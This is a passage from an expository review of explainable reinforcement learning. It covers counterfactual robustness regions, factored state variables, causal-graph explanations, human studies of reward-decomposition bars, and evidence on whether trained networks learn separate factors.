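| Taxi is at the waiting passenger | drives into a wall, region of 9 states | picks up, 3 states | picks up, 3 states |
| Passenger is waiting elsewhere | not reported | drives the wrong way, 1 state | drives the right way, 125 states |

The three pick-up states differ only in the destination, as they should, because the destination doesn't matter before pick-up. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one unit changes the action. The region for the driving decision covers a quarter of the 500 possible states.

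So a good policy can have a small region or a large one, and the size means little unless one knows how narrow the right conditions are. Elashkin and Grumberg took a region of three in Taxi as a sign of precision, but in a second test world, an empty room, they took one state's region of only two as a sign of brittleness.

The method is well suited to finding habits. Recall the agent that always arrives at the door with the key. If it has learned to act on its position alone, then "at the door without the key" lies inside the robustness region of "at the door with the key". For an agent that pays attention to the key, the same state is a minimal counterfactual. The search looks at such states even if the agent would never reach them by itself. (In Taxi, 96 of the 500 states can't occur at all, and a strange action there may be harmless.)

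However, listing every state in the region takes a lot of computation. If a policy for thirty machines depends on only two of them, the region can contain 268 million states, although "the choice depends on machines 1 and 2" would describe it completely. A shorter version of the search stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals.

### Other variables, other explanations

Elashkin and Grumberg point out that a state usually has several sensible factorizations, and that the choice affects which states count as close. Their Taxi model gives the passenger's location as one of five labels, so a state with the passenger at a different stop is one unit away. If the model instead recorded the passenger's row and column as numbers, plus a yes-or-no variable for being on board, the nearest such state would be four units away. "The passenger is waiting elsewhere" would then no longer be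 among the minimal counterfactuals for the pick-up, even though the policy would be the same.

The policy doesn't determine which version is right. One can prefer the variables people already use, or those the agent can control separately, but that choice depends on the audience or the controls. The rotated coordinates of the point on the floor predict equally well, and changing only one of them moves the point diagonally. A person could name that coordinate but would probably not find it useful.

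Learned variables add the risk that one of them mixes several true ones. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues inspect a learned variable by stepping through its values and showing the images that go with each. In Taxi, the variables that track the passengers change in a recognisable way. But these pictures don't isolate a variable as STACHE does. For DoorKey, each picture is a random observation with the chosen value, so everything correlated with the variable changes too. The figure also leaves out the elements that the agent can't control. The learned variables for DoorKey are partly mixed, so a label based on the pictures could easily be wrong.

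### Following causes through a graph

A graph of influences can explain an action whose benefit comes later and in another part of the system. Suppose three machines form a one-way chain and only machine 3 earns reward. The path through the graph from machine 1 to the reward explains why the agent reboots machine 1 when it is down. Machine 1 helps keep machine 2 running, which helps keep machine 3 running and earning reward.

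*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2019) explains an agent's actions with an action influence model, a causal graph over state variables with actions attached to its arrows. A person supplies the graph, and the method learns the equations relating its variables from the agent's experience. To answer "why not action B?", it runs the equations for the chosen action and for B and reports the differences. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu et al., 2023) learns the graph as well, and explains an action by tracing causal chains from it through the variables to the rewards. The paper reports that the model stays accurate enough for the agent to learn from.

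Such a graph describes the world, but the agent may not use it to choose actions. Madumal and colleagues use graphs like this to explain agents that have no model of the world. The chain of machines gives a good reason to reboot machine 1, but a network that reboots the lowest-numbered broken machine would get the same explanation.

Even a perfect transition model can't answer every "why" question. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish what we can infer from an observation, what an action would do, and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and they put explanation on the third level. Suppose 80% of mild cases survive without a drug and 90% survive with it, and one patient with a mild case died without getting the drug. If the drug never kills anyone who would have survived without it, it saves 10 of every 20 patients who would otherwise die, so the probability that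 it would have saved this patient is 50%. But the survival rates would be the same if the drug saved all 20 and killed 10 others, and then the probability would be 100%. The model therefore only narrows this probability to between 50% and 100%.

### What people learn from these explanations

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. Each participant watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game and saw reward bars, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that matter most), both, or neither. Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

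People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the difference for saliency maps was marginal (p = 0.086). Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected to be punished for attacking its own side even when it was attacking enemies. This happened because the agent was trained with SARSA, which learns the value of acting with occasional random moves, including random attacks on friends.

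Participants also predicted each action before seeing its explanation, and their predictions didn't improve over the 14 decisions. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, no group did better than random guessing. In three decisions, the people with all the information were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. Some participants with both explanations complained that they couldn't work out which factors mattered.

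Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran two online studies, one using a driving simulation with 127 people and one using Pacman with 159. They trained several agents with different priorities and asked people which of two reward types each agent prioritized. Showing people bars for each reward type improved their answers in both studies. One driving agent received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars for this agent's most important decisions answered correctly 55% of the time, compared with 26% for people who watched videos of the same decisions. Satisfaction and confidence hardly changed, so people's own ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

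Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this task suits the method unusually well, because the bars plot almost exactly what participants were asked about. Their agents were also trained with HRA. The bars showed the numbers the agents acted on, but under HRA those numbers need not match the rewards the agents later received. Neither human study used the training method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend for explanations.

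Madumal and colleagues tested explanations based on causal graphs with 120 participants who watched agents play StarCraft II. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), these explanations helped participants predict the agent's behavior better than the alternatives did and satisfied them more, but did not increase their trust.

There is little evidence from human studies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only ten works that explain decisions through expected rewards. The three human studies above used games or simulations, and their participants had nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. These studies compared explanations, not agents with and without factored state representations, so they can't show that a factored agent is easier to understand. Elashkin and Grumberg did not test STACHE on people, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues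 did not test whether people can read their learned variables.

### Separate factors inside trained networks

If ordinary training already produced separate factors, people could look for them in existing networks instead of building them in. The best evidence that it does comes from networks trained to predict. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Five hidden processes generated each sequence, and each combination of their outputs was written as a single symbol out of 432, so nothing in a symbol showed that it combined five outputs.

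A good predictor has to track the probable state of each of the five three-state processes. Tracking them jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed about 135. Varying one process while holding the other four fixed showed which directions in the network changed with that process. The dimensions found for each process added up to 14, but together they spanned 12, so the directions for different processes overlapped only slightly.

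Tracking factors separately loses information when an observation links them. For example, when the single alarm for two machines is on, separate beliefs would leave a 1/9 chance that both machines work, even though this is impossible. Shai and colleagues created such a link by replacing some symbols with random ones. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more only later, if the noise was strong. This suggests that the networks tend to learn separate factors even when doing so loses information, at least early in training.

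The experiment used data generated from independent factors, and varying one factor at a time requires already knowing what the factors are. An agent's own behaviour often correlates variables, as with the key and the door, so the result may not hold for networks that learn to act.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample. It compares two networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so one can display every neuron's behaviour as an image. The first evolved to draw a skull as visitors to a website repeatedly picked the pictures they liked, and the second learned to draw the same skull by gradient descent. Their outputs are practically identical, but the evolved network builds the picture from whole, regular features, while the trained one uses disconnected fragments that also affect unrelated parts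 of the image.

The two findings are compatible because Shai and colleagues looked for groups of directions in a network that had seen many combinations of independent factors, whereas Kumar and colleagues looked at single neurons in a network that had learned one picture. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) show that training can be changed to favour regular features. They add a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, and penalise the first when its activations are hard to compress. With this penalty, networks that draw a butterfly develop more symmetric neurons, though the researchers judged this by eye. A transformer learning division modulo 97 generalised in about one-twelfth as many steps as it did with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) alone, but faster generalisation doesn't show that people can understand the resulting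 network.

A network's behaviour doesn't determine its internal representations. *Learning the identity* (2026) notes that one can insert any invertible transformation after one layer and undo it in the next without changing the output. Training determines which version appears. Vafidis and Bhargava (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove that a network that solves enough classification tasks optimally must represent the hidden variables behind them, provided each task's decision boundary is linear in those variables.

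The training objective strongly affects how a network that learns to act represents states. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO to solve the same maze, with identical networks up to the output layers. DQN gave similar activations to states that an MDP homomorphism would merge, such as mirror-image corridors, while PPO gave similar activations to states with the same best action. These patterns are clearly different, because only 5% of the state pairs with the same best action are also equivalent under the homomorphism. A third learner, which estimates values like DQN but collects data like PPO, had DQN's pattern. Someone who looked for the maze's symmetry inside these agents would find it in DQN but not in PPO, although both reach the goal.

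An agent may also not represent an obvious variable in any readable form. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies an agent that has a recurrent memory and must survive in an open arena. The researchers could read the agent's position from its memory only if they had also trained the agent to predict that position. Otherwise, their decoder did no better than chance.
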